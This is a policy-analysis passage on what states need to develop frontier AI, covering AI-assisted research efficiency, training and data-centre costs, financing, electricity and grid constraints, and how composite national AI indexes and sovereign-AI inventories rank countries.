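AI models may reduce the number of experts a developer needs. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this on eight unpublished research tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model being tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results. A separate coding agent, the same for everyone, ran the experiments on a single H100 for up to 40 hours of chip time. Twenty-four human experts, some recently at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, worked under the same limits. The best human attempt on each task was the standard for comparison.

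The main score, a compute multiplier, is the chip time the best expert needed to reach a given result divided by the chip time the model needed. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It cost $282 per attempt on average, against $9,123 for a human. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

These were well-defined problems that somebody else had chosen, and they came with a reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. None of the 540 AI submissions they classified contained a genuinely new component, but none of the human submissions did either, which weakens this as an objection.

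Models seem to be worse at choosing what to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether they could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the researchers agreed with one another about 77 per cent of the time. A laboratory can probably run experiments with fewer people, but it still needs some to set the direction and keep a large cluster working. Nobody has yet measured how small a team could train a frontier model with AI help.

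States without secure access to the best models would gain less. The American government could cut them off, as it did in June 2026, and the models sometimes refuse tasks. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of the eight tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn left out Fable 5.0 because it refused so many.

Open-weight models are the safer choice, but they are weaker. GLM 5.3 scored 0.59 and Kimi K3 scored 0.45, so both used chip time less efficiently than the best human experts. Opus 5.5 would need about a quarter of the time GLM 5.3 needs to reach the same result on the same hardware. At the recent rate of doubling, that gap equals about six months of progress.

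Given the full 40 hours, though, both open models closed 89 per cent of the gap between a naive solution and the best expert's result. A state with chips but few experts could download these models today. They would help it reach a fixed level of capability sooner, but probably not catch up with the leaders.

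## Money and electricity

Besides a research team, a state needs money for computing power and enough electricity to run the chips. The United States has the most capital, and China generates the most electricity. But the size of an economy or a power system is a poor guide to what a country can build, because the government also has to keep spending every year and connect very large sites to the grid before their chips are out of date.

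### The run, the cluster and the programme

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $40 million to train, on hardware that cost $800 million to buy. The training cost is so much lower because it includes only the value that the hardware lost during the run, plus electricity. Chips lose value as better ones come out. For a run that uses H chip-hours, the hardware cost is roughly

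V × (H / 8,760) × 0.32

where V is the value of one chip when the run starts and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The 0.32 is the annual rate of decline, which compounds to a loss of about 28 per cent over a full year. A 100-day run therefore uses up about 9 per cent of the value of its cluster.

A company that will reuse its cluster can reasonably put the cost of GPT-4 at $40 million. A government without a cluster would have to raise the $800 million to buy one, or rent. Renting at public cloud prices about doubles the cost of the training runs that Cottier and colleagues studied.

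They applied the method to 41 models that were in the top ten by training computation when released, and found that costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (90 per cent confidence interval: 2.0 to 2.9). If that trend continued, the most expensive model would cost about a billion dollars by the start of 2027.

Costs seem to have grown a little more slowly since then. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's database up to July 2026 and finds that the most expensive run cost about $400 million, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's. The 2.4-fold annual trend would have reached $740 million by that month. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a faster rate, 3.5-fold a year since 2020, which would have reached $2.6 billion. But Poleg's figure covers only runs that outsiders can estimate, and there have probably been larger ones. The figure fits what is known about Grok 4. A run of Grok 4's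 size, with 145,000 H100s working for 100 days, would cost about $700 million at two dollars per chip per hour, or about $350 million by the method that gives $40 million for GPT-4.

The leading clusters, by contrast, have grown much faster than forecasters expected. In November 2025 Abecassis and colleagues published these projections:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
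| Leading cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

SpaceX's Colossus 2 already has some 550,000 chips. At Woodward and Rogoyski's price of $3 billion to $5 billion per 100,000 chips, it would have cost between $16.5 billion and $27.5 billion. That is three to five times the 2026 projection and close to the 2028 projection. Nobody outside the companies can check the projected cost of $1.1 billion for a training run.

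Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre in the United States at $38 billion, and its running costs at $0.9 billion a year. Epoch AI spreads the up-front cost over the life of the equipment and arrives at a total of $8.5 billion a year. The total would be about $13 billion a year if the servers stayed useful for three years and $7 billion if they stayed useful for seven.

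A programme that keeps up with the frontier costs even more. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, a rate of almost $40 billion a year. It spent $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's budget for 2026 is about $50 billion.

Some of this money pays for serving customers. According to press reports used by Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on running its models for users. If research still accounts for 60% of the total, Anthropic's research computing now costs about $24 billion a year.

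Following the frontier costs far less than leading it. Denain and Wu found that MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing in a year and Z.ai spent $216 million, in periods that ended in 2025. OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024. Z.ai's figure excludes hardware it owned, and both companies have probably increased their spending since. Even so, a state willing to stay some months behind could do it for a small fraction of the leaders' budgets, as long as there was someone to follow.

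### Where the capital comes from

American technology companies supply most of the money. Five of them expect to invest up to $828 billion in 2026: $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Google's parent Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft, up to $145 billion for Meta and up to $88 billion for SpaceX (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). By the end of September, the four largest spenders among them had spent more than $515 billion, about 70 per cent of their plans for the year (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*).

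Even these companies are straining to pay for their capital investment. In the third quarter, all five except Microsoft spent more on it than their operations brought in, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, and some are borrowing or raising money to cover the difference.

A developer with much less cash can still raise very large sums if richer companies back it. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American data centres. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt to the plan. About $15 billion is for building five data centres. The other $34.5 billion is for a separate company to buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. That company repays the lenders from the rent.

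Broadcom, which profits when Google's chips sell, promised to absorb most of the losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Most of the lenders with this protection accepted interest of 5.75 per cent, while those without it wanted 8.5 per cent. The unprotected lenders are also repaid last, so Broadcom's promise explains only part of the difference. A government could give a national developer a similar guarantee, but it would then carry the risk that customers never came. Lenders to Anthropic could judge that risk from the company's fast-growing sales.

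Anthropic's deal also shows that the amounts announced, committed and spent can differ widely. Lenders have committed the $34.5 billion for chips but release it in stages as the machines arrive, and they expect to have released about $24 billion by summer 2027. Larger announcements are less definite. Stanford HAI records that the Stargate venture, whose partners include OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX, announced between $100 billion and $500 billion of American data centres by 2029. Its site at Abilene, Texas, accounts for about $32 billion, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

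The most quoted national comparison is private investment in AI. Stanford HAI's figures for 2025 are $285.9 billion for the United States, three-quarters of it in California, and $12.4 billion for China (The Next Web, 2026). This ratio of 23 to one exaggerates the American lead because it counts only money that investors put into AI companies. It leaves out what a company like Alibaba spends from its own revenue, and most of what the Chinese state spends. Abecassis and colleagues cite forecasts that in 2025 American companies would spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure and China nearly $100 billion, a ratio of about three to one.

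Chinese state money has gone mainly into the supply chain. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), puts it at more than $150 billion since 2014, plus a package of up to $47.5 billion in 2024. China also announced a $138 billion state-backed fund in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Chinese developers need such support more than American ones do because they sell much less. The six leading Chinese AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to Epoch AI. In the United States, public money hardly matters. Stanford HAI reports that federal AI contracts and grants totaled about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024, so a ranking by government budgets would badly understate American strength.

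Gulf governments invest through sovereign funds. In May 2025 Saudi Arabia's fund launched the AI company HUMAIN. Energy Connects' *AI infrastructure is an energy decision before it is a technology decision* lists HUMAIN's first partnerships, which include a $10 billion project with the chip designer AMD and a $5 billion one with Amazon. The Emirati fund MGX is backing a data-centre venture in France worth more than $30 billion. All these sums are announced figures and include money from the foreign partners.

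Europe has plenty of savings but has been slow to spend them on AI. Norway's sovereign fund is twice the size of Saudi Arabia's. France has announced €109 billion of investment pledges, and the European Union has committed about €20 billion to building AI gigafactories. In June 2025 the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in building them. The same month, the first Nvidia chips arrived at Abilene, and about 100,000 were running there by December. When Phillips-Robins and colleagues published their study a year later, nobody had begun to build a gigafactory.

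### One programme as a share of national output

The next table takes Anthropic's spending as the cost of keeping up in late 2026 and compares it with the rounded GDP of three countries that might attempt a frontier programme. The last column shows the cost a year later if spending tripled, roughly as fast as OpenAI's has been growing.

| Country | Annual output | Research computing, $24 billion | All computing, $40 billion | All computing after tripling, $120 billion |
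|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | $4 trillion | 0.6% | 1.0% | 3% |
| France | $3.5 trillion | 0.7% | 1.1% | 3.4% |
| United Arab Emirates | $0.6 trillion | 4% | 7% | 20% |

Britain or France could afford Anthropic's current annual budget, which is roughly half of what either country spends on defence. The five American companies will invest about 2.5 per cent of American output this year, and a similar share of British or French output would cover Anthropic's budget twice over. The United Arab Emirates would find it much harder to pay, although its sovereign funds hold assets worth several times its annual output.

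The growth in costs is the bigger problem. Abecassis and colleagues write of a wartime economy, which seems too strong for Britain and France at 2026 prices but would be about right if costs tripled each year for another two years. Leicht estimates that an allied project would cost $500 billion over four years, or $125 billion a year, which is close to the last column of the table.

Spending may not keep tripling. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), world investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 per cent of world output. OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its chips, but within a few years they will have little left to take. After that, the leaders could keep growing at this pace only if total investment more than doubled every year, which Epoch AI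 thinks is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. If the leaders' budgets level off instead, a rich mid-sized country could afford to match one of them for as long as it had the political will.

A company also recovers much of its spending from customers. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was well above its computing bill. A national programme with few customers would have to cover nearly all its costs from taxes, and voters would see the full amount.

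### From chips to gigawatts

At the end of 2025, OpenAI's data centres had a power capacity of 1.9 gigawatts, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. That is about 1.1 kilowatts each. Newer Nvidia chips need less power per H100-equivalent, while Chinese chips need considerably more. Huawei's Horinger campus, for example, will have 286 megawatts of cooling for about 104,000 H100-equivalents when its fourth building opens, which implies up to 2.75 kilowatts each.

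Every serious candidate has enough energy for a single training run. A run the size of Grok 4's, on 145,000 H100s, would draw about 160 megawatts and use 0.38 terawatt-hours over 100 days, little more than a thousandth of what British power stations generate in a year.

A whole programme uses much more. OpenAI expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, and Epoch AI uses 12 as an illustrative figure. The table shows how much of each country's electricity a company of that size would use if it ran at full power all year. The build times are Phillips-Robins and colleagues' estimates of how long a large data centre takes from project approval to the first working chips.

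| Country or region | Annual generation (terawatt-hours) | 1.9 gigawatts | 12 gigawatts | Build time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 9,500 | 0.2% | 1% | Not estimated |
| United States | 4,300 | 0.4% | 2% | 24 months |
| Gulf states together | 800 | 2% | 13% | 22 months (UAE) |
| France | about 525 | 3% | 20% | 2 to 3 years |
| United Kingdom | about 290 | 6% | 36% | 34 months |

Epoch AI estimates that 30 gigawatts, about what all American AI data centres may need by late 2027, would take half of France's power and 90 per cent of Britain's. The French and British totals are calculated from those shares. Either country could supply a company as large as OpenAI was in 2025, but Britain would have to build many more power stations to supply one as large as OpenAI is projected to be in 2027.

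### Grid connections and build times

Annual generation is still the wrong figure for judging what a country can do in the next few years. It is a national total for the year, whereas a data centre needs hundreds of megawatts in one place, day and night, from a particular date. Most grids have spare capacity except at peak times. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an International Energy Agency estimate that the United States and the European Union could take on about 110 gigawatts of new data centres if these cut their demand on the grid for 1 per cent of the time. The obstacles are getting permission to connect and then getting the equipment. In North America, large transformers take more than two years to arrive, and sometimes five.

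Delay raises a project's cost and also leaves the country further behind its competitors. A British project opens ten months later than an American one, and if world computing capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, it will grow 2.7-fold in that time. A cluster that would have been among the world's largest on the American schedule would be ordinary by the time it opened in Britain.

The United States builds quickly mainly because developers can choose among 50 states and generate their own power. At Abilene, OpenAI got a permit for gas turbines within two weeks of applying. On-site generation can save a year or more, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues think that without it, American build times would look more like Germany's, which at 42 months are the slowest they found. But on-site generation is expensive and hard to scale to several gigawatts, and GE Vernova, one of the largest turbine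 makers, has sold out through 2028. Public opposition to data centres is also growing, and legislators in several states have proposed bills to block them.

China, by contrast, is limited by chips rather than electricity. Its officials can override local objections, and construction is cheap. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates that a 400-megawatt data centre costs about $2.4 billion to build in China and $4 billion in the United States, excluding chips. Even at Horinger's 2.75 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, all the AI chips that Huawei will make in 2026 would need only about 2.4 gigawatts, or 0.2 per cent of China's electricity. China's large electricity surplus therefore lets it put up with inefficient chips.

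Emirati officials can order state-owned utilities to put AI projects first, which largely explains the 22-month estimate for the UAE. That estimate excludes the effects of the war with Iran, in which strikes hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026 and damaged a third in Bahrain. Insurers now charge far more to cover such sites. The whole Gulf generates less than a fifth as much electricity as the United States, so it could host several very large campuses but not an industry on the American scale.

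France is better placed than its total suggests. The government has found 12 sites that already have land permits and four more, beside power stations, that it says can connect almost immediately. A single one-gigawatt campus would use less than 2 per cent of French electricity. If France wanted a frontier-scale cluster within three years, money and chips would probably be bigger obstacles than the grid.

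Britain's grid is a more serious obstacle. Connections take about three years in Scotland and can take five or more elsewhere. The estimate of 34 months is lower because it allows for projects that generate their own power at first. The government hopes that its AI Growth Zones, where data centres get faster planning approval, will shorten the wait for a connection by up to five years. If they do, Britain could build about as fast as the United States, but it would soon reach the limit of its total electricity generation, which France is further from reaching.

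All these estimates start from project approval and leave out the time needed to obtain land and planning permission, so real projects take longer. They also assume an ordinary data centre of about 100 megawatts, and a frontier cluster needs several times that much power.

### Two models of where data centres pay

Two economic models of where companies should want to build data centres were published in the summer of 2026. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin 2026), a World Bank working paper, covers 85 countries and examines whether poorer ones with cheap electricity could sell computing power abroad. Hardware makes up roughly 90 per cent of the cost of computing and costs about the same everywhere, so production costs differ by only 12 to 20 per cent between countries, even after Lokshin corrects for energy subsidies.

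Lokshin then adds the obstacles to trade. The model treats the delay caused by distance from the customer like a shipping cost. Buyers also apply a "sovereignty premium", treating computing from a country they do not trust as more expensive than it is. With this premium included, poorer countries lose nearly all their potential sales to rich ones. Finance adds to the disadvantage, since an operator that pays ten percentage points more for capital than a large American firm has extra costs of about $0.29 per chip-hour, roughly four times the difference in electricity costs among the 20 cheapest producers. Lokshin concludes that poorer countries lack institutional credibility more than cheap power. Buyers and lenders want stable regulation, enforceable rules on data, power contracts that will hold and a government on good terms with their own.

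Investment patterns fit this conclusion. Kyrgyzstan is the cheapest potential producer of the 85 but has only five megawatts of data centres, while Malaysia, India and Brazil attract far more investment with middling costs. But Kyrgyzstan also has a small economy and few nearby customers, which could explain the low investment. Distrust is much harder to measure than the price of electricity, so the finding that costs differ little is more reliable than any estimate of how much distrust matters.

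Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a 100-megawatt data centre over 12 years in ten countries. In the United States it would be worth about $10 billion. A year's delay would reduce that by $550 million, more than the $441 million lost if electricity prices doubled or the $338 million lost if states withdrew their usual tax breaks. The UAE ranked first, the United States second and Germany last. This order is fragile, because the UAE leads the United States by only 3.5 per cent and a year's delay would drop the United States to fifth. A 5 per cent rise in revenue adds 8.5 per cent to a site's value, so errors in forecasting demand could easily outweigh the differences between countries.

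Chips cost about the same everywhere and make up most of the bill, so cheaper electricity can't save a developer very much. Reliable power matters a good deal, because a data centre earns nothing until it has a connection. In both models, the remaining differences come largely from government, either from how quickly it issues permits or from how far investors trust it to keep its promises. Both models are therefore evidence against the common belief, which Energy Connects shares, that cheap and reliable power is the Gulf's most durable advantage.

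The two models treat finance differently because they rest on different assumptions about who borrows. In the Carnegie model, Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that a large American company pays for every site and can raise capital at the same cost everywhere, so a country's own borrowing costs don't affect where it ranks. In the World Bank model, Lokshin allows for local operators who borrow at local rates. The Carnegie model is therefore a better guide to where Microsoft or Google might build, while the World Bank model is more useful for judging whether a country could build for itself.

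Neither one ranks countries by their ability to develop frontier AI. A government that wants its own model for security reasons can accept a 20 per cent higher cost, or a site that never makes a profit, but it cannot so easily avoid slow grid connections or expensive credit.

### Hosting and developing

A country that does well in these models may get large data centres without getting any closer to building a frontier model. Armenia, for example, is installing 50,000 AI chips as part of a $4 billion project, according to Lokshin. If the chips are at least as fast as H100s, they could complete a training run the size of GPT-4's in under two weeks. Nobody expects Armenia to train such a model, because the chips will be used by whoever rents them.

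The same separation exists between companies. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1, a Tennessee site with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. SpaceX, which competes with Anthropic, owns both sites and receives the rent, but Anthropic keeps the model weights, training code and data, and its researchers work elsewhere. If a rival with its own frontier laboratory learns little from hosting Anthropic, a government without a laboratory will learn even less.

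A foreign firm's data centre employs technicians who keep the power, cooling and servers working, but the people who design training runs can work from another continent. The host country cannot use the chips for its own projects unless the contract allows it. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) makes the same point about regions within a network. A region may have the power and water to run AI workloads but be unable to run them because outsiders own or govern the machines. In the Gulf, American chip licences add further outside control.

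Phillips-Robins and colleagues agree that a host does not automatically control the models a foreign firm trains there, but argue that hosting still has value. A government can tax and inspect a data centre on its soil, and can bargain with a company that has billions of dollars invested in the country. They also suggest that large data centres may attract researchers over time. Malaysia, one of the largest recipients of data-centre investment in the developing world, has not yet produced a developer near the frontier, though most of its sites are too new for this to disprove the suggestion.

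Hosts could get more by bargaining for their own computing power before construction starts. At 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, a tenth of a one-gigawatt campus could power about 90,000 H100-equivalents. That is enough to complete a training run the size of GPT-4's in about a week, or one the size of Grok 4's in a little over five months. The host would also need its own engineers and the right to keep using the chips if the foreign firm or that firm's government objected.

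## Rankings that combine the indicators

Ministers and journalists who want to know which countries lead in AI usually look up a composite index, which combines measurements such as chips, researchers, money and electricity into a single score for each country. Several organisations publish these indexes, and their rankings conflict. The United States comes first in most of them but tenth in one from 2026.

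### How a composite index is made

Index makers choose indicators, convert them to a common scale, weight them and add them up. Every step can change how the countries rank.

Conversion is necessary because nobody can add patents to gigawatts. A common method gives the lowest country 0 and the highest 1, and places the rest in proportion:

score = (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Scaling scores linearly from 0 for the lowest country to 1 for the highest preserves large gaps. Suppose three countries have 10,000, 100,000 and a million AI chips. The middle country scores 0.09. Taking logarithms first raises its score to 0.5, because each country has ten times as many chips as the one below it. Logarithms keep one very high value from pushing all the other scores close together, and NIPFP, an Indian research institute for public finance, uses them for patents and investment in its own index.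 For frontier AI, though, readers need to see the size of the gap.

The makers of these rankings also choose between totals and figures per head. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024) reports that, under the default weights of Stanford HAI's index, the United States has a substantial lead on totals, but small countries such as Singapore rank highest per head. For frontier AI, totals are the better basis for comparing both chips and researchers.

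The choice of weights, though often distrusted, sometimes has little effect on a ranking. NIPFP gave its three components equal weight, then recalculated with a statistical method that derives the weights from the data, and the two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation above 0.99. This happens when countries that do well on one component also do well on the others. Weights can still affect the rank of a country with uneven scores, such as the United Arab Emirates, which has plenty of capital but no secure supply of chips.

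### What the main indexes measure

The Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) separates indexes of AI development and adoption from indexes of AI governance, and notes that a few cover both. Hardly any of the indexes are designed to show which states could build a frontier model.

Stanford HAI's Global AI Vibrancy Tool compares how active 36 countries are in AI. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) extended the data to 2024 and cut the number of indicators. AI Spectrum India reports that 23 now count towards the score, down from 42. The indicators fall into seven pillars: research, talent, infrastructure, the economy, responsible AI, policy and public opinion. The default weights reflect the team's own view of what matters, according to Stanford HAI's *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, and users can change them.

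Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub After US* reports scores of 78.60 for the United States, 36.95 for China, 21.59 for India and 17.24 for South Korea, with the United Kingdom fifth. Scores in much of the top 20 are close, so a country can move several places without changing much itself. Eastern Eye describes India's jump from seventh place for 2023 to third for 2024. But the previous edition had ranked India fourth for 2023, so the new method alone had moved it down three places for that year. Stanford HAI plans another update by the end of 2026, and until then its ranking covers only the period before DeepSeek-R1.

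The Global AI Index, which Tortoise Media launched in 2019 and The Observer now publishes, is meant to measure a country's overall AI capacity. It is unrelated to the index of the same name from WITSA (2026), an industry alliance. The sixth edition, from 2025, compares 93 countries on 108 indicators, according to Taiwan News. These cover talent, infrastructure, operating environment, research, development, the commercial ecosystem and government strategy. Some measure total capacity and others measure capacity relative to population or the economy, as Security Informed explained when the 2024 edition came out, and this mixture helps Singapore rank third.

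Parts of the Global AI Index have little to do with building models. Its operating environment category, for example, includes legislation and public trust, but a government can train a very capable model that the public doesn't trust. In an earlier edition, the United States scored 100 and China 54, and Raconteur attributes China's low score partly to its operating environment. Italy came first in that category.

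The comparison by the consulting firm BCG (2026) comes closest to frontier development, because it treats countries as suppliers of AI. It uses 19 variables in six groups: capital, talent, intellectual property, data, energy and compute. It counts national totals instead of figures per person. On nearly every variable, the highest country scores 1 and the others score in proportion. Each group's score is the simple average of its variables, except for data, where BCG multiplies the number of mobile-broadband subscriptions by a score for their affordability. BCG does not number a top ten, but it puts the United States ahead of China and calls the European Union the strongest of the middle powers.

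BCG's compute score shows how averaging can mislead. Half of the score is total data-centre capacity, because BCG found no comparable figures for AI alone. The other half is access to advanced chips, which BCG marks as 1, 0.75 or 0.5 depending on export controls. A country with free access and no data centres would therefore score 0.5. The European Union has 12 gigawatts of data centres and the United States about 50, so with full marks for access the EU would score about 0.62. China has 31 gigawatts, and with the lowest mark for access it would score 0.56. Yet Pilz and colleagues recorded more than twice as much AI computing power in China as in the EU.

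The Government AI Readiness Index (Iida, Rahim and colleagues, 2026), from the British consultancy Oxford Insights, measures how far governments can harness AI to benefit the public. It scores 195 countries on 69 indicators in six pillars: policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, public-sector adoption, development and diffusion, and resilience. France comes second and China eighth. China ranks second to the United States on both AI infrastructure and development and diffusion, but it scores only 49 out of 100 for public-sector adoption, against 97 for France. Iida and colleagues think China's overall rank probably understates its abilities, partly because outsiders can see so little of what its government does.

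The six pillars cannot have equal weight in this ranking. A plain average of the published scores would put Denmark fifth and China twelfth, but the index puts Denmark eleventh and China eighth. The two countries tie on policy capacity, and China leads only on infrastructure and on development and diffusion, so those two pillars together must count for more than their equal share. A country's place still depends heavily on how well it governs AI. By contrast, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) scores what a country's AI policies provide on paper and treats its computing power, economy and talent as background.

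### Why the order changes below the first two

Stanford HAI, BCG and the Global AI Index all rank the United States first and China second. Rankings differ much more below the top two. India is third in Stanford HAI's ranking, 17th in the Global AI Index and 27th in Oxford Insights' index. Singapore is third in the Global AI Index but outside the top five in Stanford HAI's ranking.

Even the gap between the United States and China, the top two, varies between indices. The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, a government body, compiles an index of 46 countries with Peking University. 刘 (2026) reports in *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布* that this index gives the United States 78.44 and China 60.49. Stanford HAI gives the United States almost the same score, but China has 77 per cent of the American score in the Chinese index and 47 per cent in the Stanford one. In the Chinese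 index, the gap shrank from 22.02 points for 2023 to 17.95 for 2025, although the institute says that China still has less AI computing power and that the gap in venture capital has grown.

Fierce Network's *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index* (2026), an opinion article on a telecoms news site, has the most unusual ranking, with China first and the United States tenth among 24 economies. It assesses how well each economy can turn AI into economic production and keep control of the systems involved. It gives equal weight to governance, utilities, connectivity, AI and compute, productive deployment, and "operational sovereignty". Chips, models and research all fall under AI and compute, so they make up only a sixth of the score. South Korea comes second, helped by having 1,220 industrial robots for every 10,000 factory workers.

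| Rank | Global AI Index (2025) | Oxford Insights (January 2026) | Fierce Network (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | United States | United States | China |
| 2 | China | France | South Korea |
| 3 | Singapore | United Kingdom | Sweden |
| 4 | United Kingdom | Netherlands | Singapore |
| 5 | South Korea | South Korea | Finland |
| 6 | France | Germany | Germany |
| 7 | Israel | Singapore | Japan |
| 8 | Canada | China | Taiwan |
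| 9 | Germany | Australia | France |
| 10 | United Arab Emirates | Norway | United States |

When Fierce Network tested other weights, the United States rose to third with more emphasis on AI and compute and fell to 11th with more emphasis on physical infrastructure. The scores are also close, with France at 88.8, the United States at 88.7 and Norway at 88.5, which Fierce Network treats as a tie. Some scores rest on the compiler's assessment of evidence instead of comparable statistics. Fierce Network's *The top 25 global AI infra index is from FNTV* (2025) explains that the compiler had OpenAI's Deep Research tool calculate the scores for the previous edition.

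The ranking may still be useful to somebody choosing where to build an automated factory. But it places Sweden above the United States, so it is a poor guide to which states an agreement on frontier AI most needs.

### When a strength can make up for a weakness

Most of these indexes average their indicators, so a high score in one area compensates for a low score in another. Whether that is reasonable depends on how the inputs work together. The next table compares two imaginary states on a scale from 0 to 1.

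| | Compute | Talent | Capital | Energy | Laboratories | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.45 | **0.60** | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| State B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | **0.50** | **0.50** |

In a hypothetical comparison, State A is rich and has excellent researchers but hardly any chips for compute, while State B is middling on all five inputs. A ranks higher on the average, but B ranks higher on the geometric mean, which multiplies the five scores and takes the fifth root, so that one very low score greatly reduces the result. B also ranks higher if only the lowest score counts. Changing the weights can reverse the order too. B overtakes A on the average once compute counts for more than about 35 per cent, if the other four inputs share the remaining weight equally.

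The choice of method also affects how much A gains from improving each indicator. Raising talent from 0.9 to 1.0 adds 0.02 to its average, and so does raising compute from 0.05 to 0.15. On the geometric mean, the extra talent raises A only from 0.42 to 0.43, while the extra compute raises it to 0.52, ahead of B. If the lowest score decides, more talent doesn't change A's result.

Averaging makes sense when one input can replace another. Money can buy chips if someone will sell them, and it can attract researchers from abroad. China's plentiful electricity lets it run inefficient chips. Good engineers can get more out of the same hardware, as DeepSeek's did. The geometric mean suits cases where one input can replace another, but this becomes harder as the shortage grows.

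A state's weakest input determines whether it can develop frontier AI if the state cannot replace that input in time, so its lowest score matters more when the deadline is shorter. A rich state that cannot import chips has no way to turn its money into a large cluster this year, but it might do so in ten years by building chip factories.

But the lowest score can mislead as well, because an index compares a country with the leader rather than with what developing frontier AI requires. According to Epoch AI, the United States had roughly 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If a score of 0.05 means a twentieth of that, State A has 800,000. That is enough for five simultaneous 100-day training runs the size of Grok 4's, and about twice what a year's research programme built around one such run would need. Compute would therefore not stop A from reaching Grok 4's level, despite its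 low score.

A better test divides what the state has by what the project needs:

capability = the lowest value of xᵢ / rᵢ

Here xᵢ is the amount of input i the state can use by the deadline, and rᵢ is the amount the project requires. A result of 1 or more means the state has enough of every input. None of the indexes above works this way. To do so, their makers would have to specify a project and a date, and they would no longer produce a general ranking of countries.

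### Inventories of national projects

Some researchers avoid the problem of weights by listing what governments are doing. The *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), tracks government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. To be included, a project needs material public support, a stated national purpose and real work on infrastructure, models or data. If the budget is publicly known, the government must contribute at least $2 million to an infrastructure project or $250,000 to a model or data project. CNAS keeps these minimums low so that it doesn't mistake a lack of money for a lack of ambition.

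CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (August 2026) counts 184 projects in 67 countries, 41 of them new in the first half of the year. India has the most, with 11, while 40 per cent of the countries have only one. However, CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* (2026) finds that the United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of disclosed investment, although these totals mix announced plans with money already spent.

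Most of the national infrastructure and model projects depend on foreign companies. More than three-fifths disclose at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those, or about half of all the projects, involve an American company. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects. Abu Dhabi's $3.5 billion "sovereign" AI cloud, for example, runs on Oracle's cloud platform with more than 4,000 Nvidia chips, and the consultancy Deloitte is helping to set it up.

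The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 per cent between April and August. Some of these projects clearly use foreign technology, so the rise may not reflect growing independence. Under CNAS's rules, any supplier of critical technology, including the chipmaker, counts as a partner. Yet all eleven partners listed for SK Telecom's A.X K1 are Korean, even though the company trained the model on up to 1,536 Nvidia H200s. CNAS lists only Spanish and EU partners for 1HealthAI, a planned Spanish supercomputer, and does not specify its chips, which will almost certainly be foreign. The share of projects that rely on foreign technology is therefore probably well above three-fifths.

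An inventory preserves technical details that a composite score would hide. A.X K1, for example, was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, which implies about 2 × 10^24 operations of pre-training, a fiftieth of California's threshold. CNAS counts 21 projects that train models from scratch, more than double the number at the end of 2024, and judges them all to be far behind the frontier. Of the 25 projects that disclose their base model, 14 use Meta's Llama. Projects in five countries, including Egypt and Thailand, now build on Alibaba's Qwen, so some governments are reducing their dependence on American models by relying on a Chinese one.

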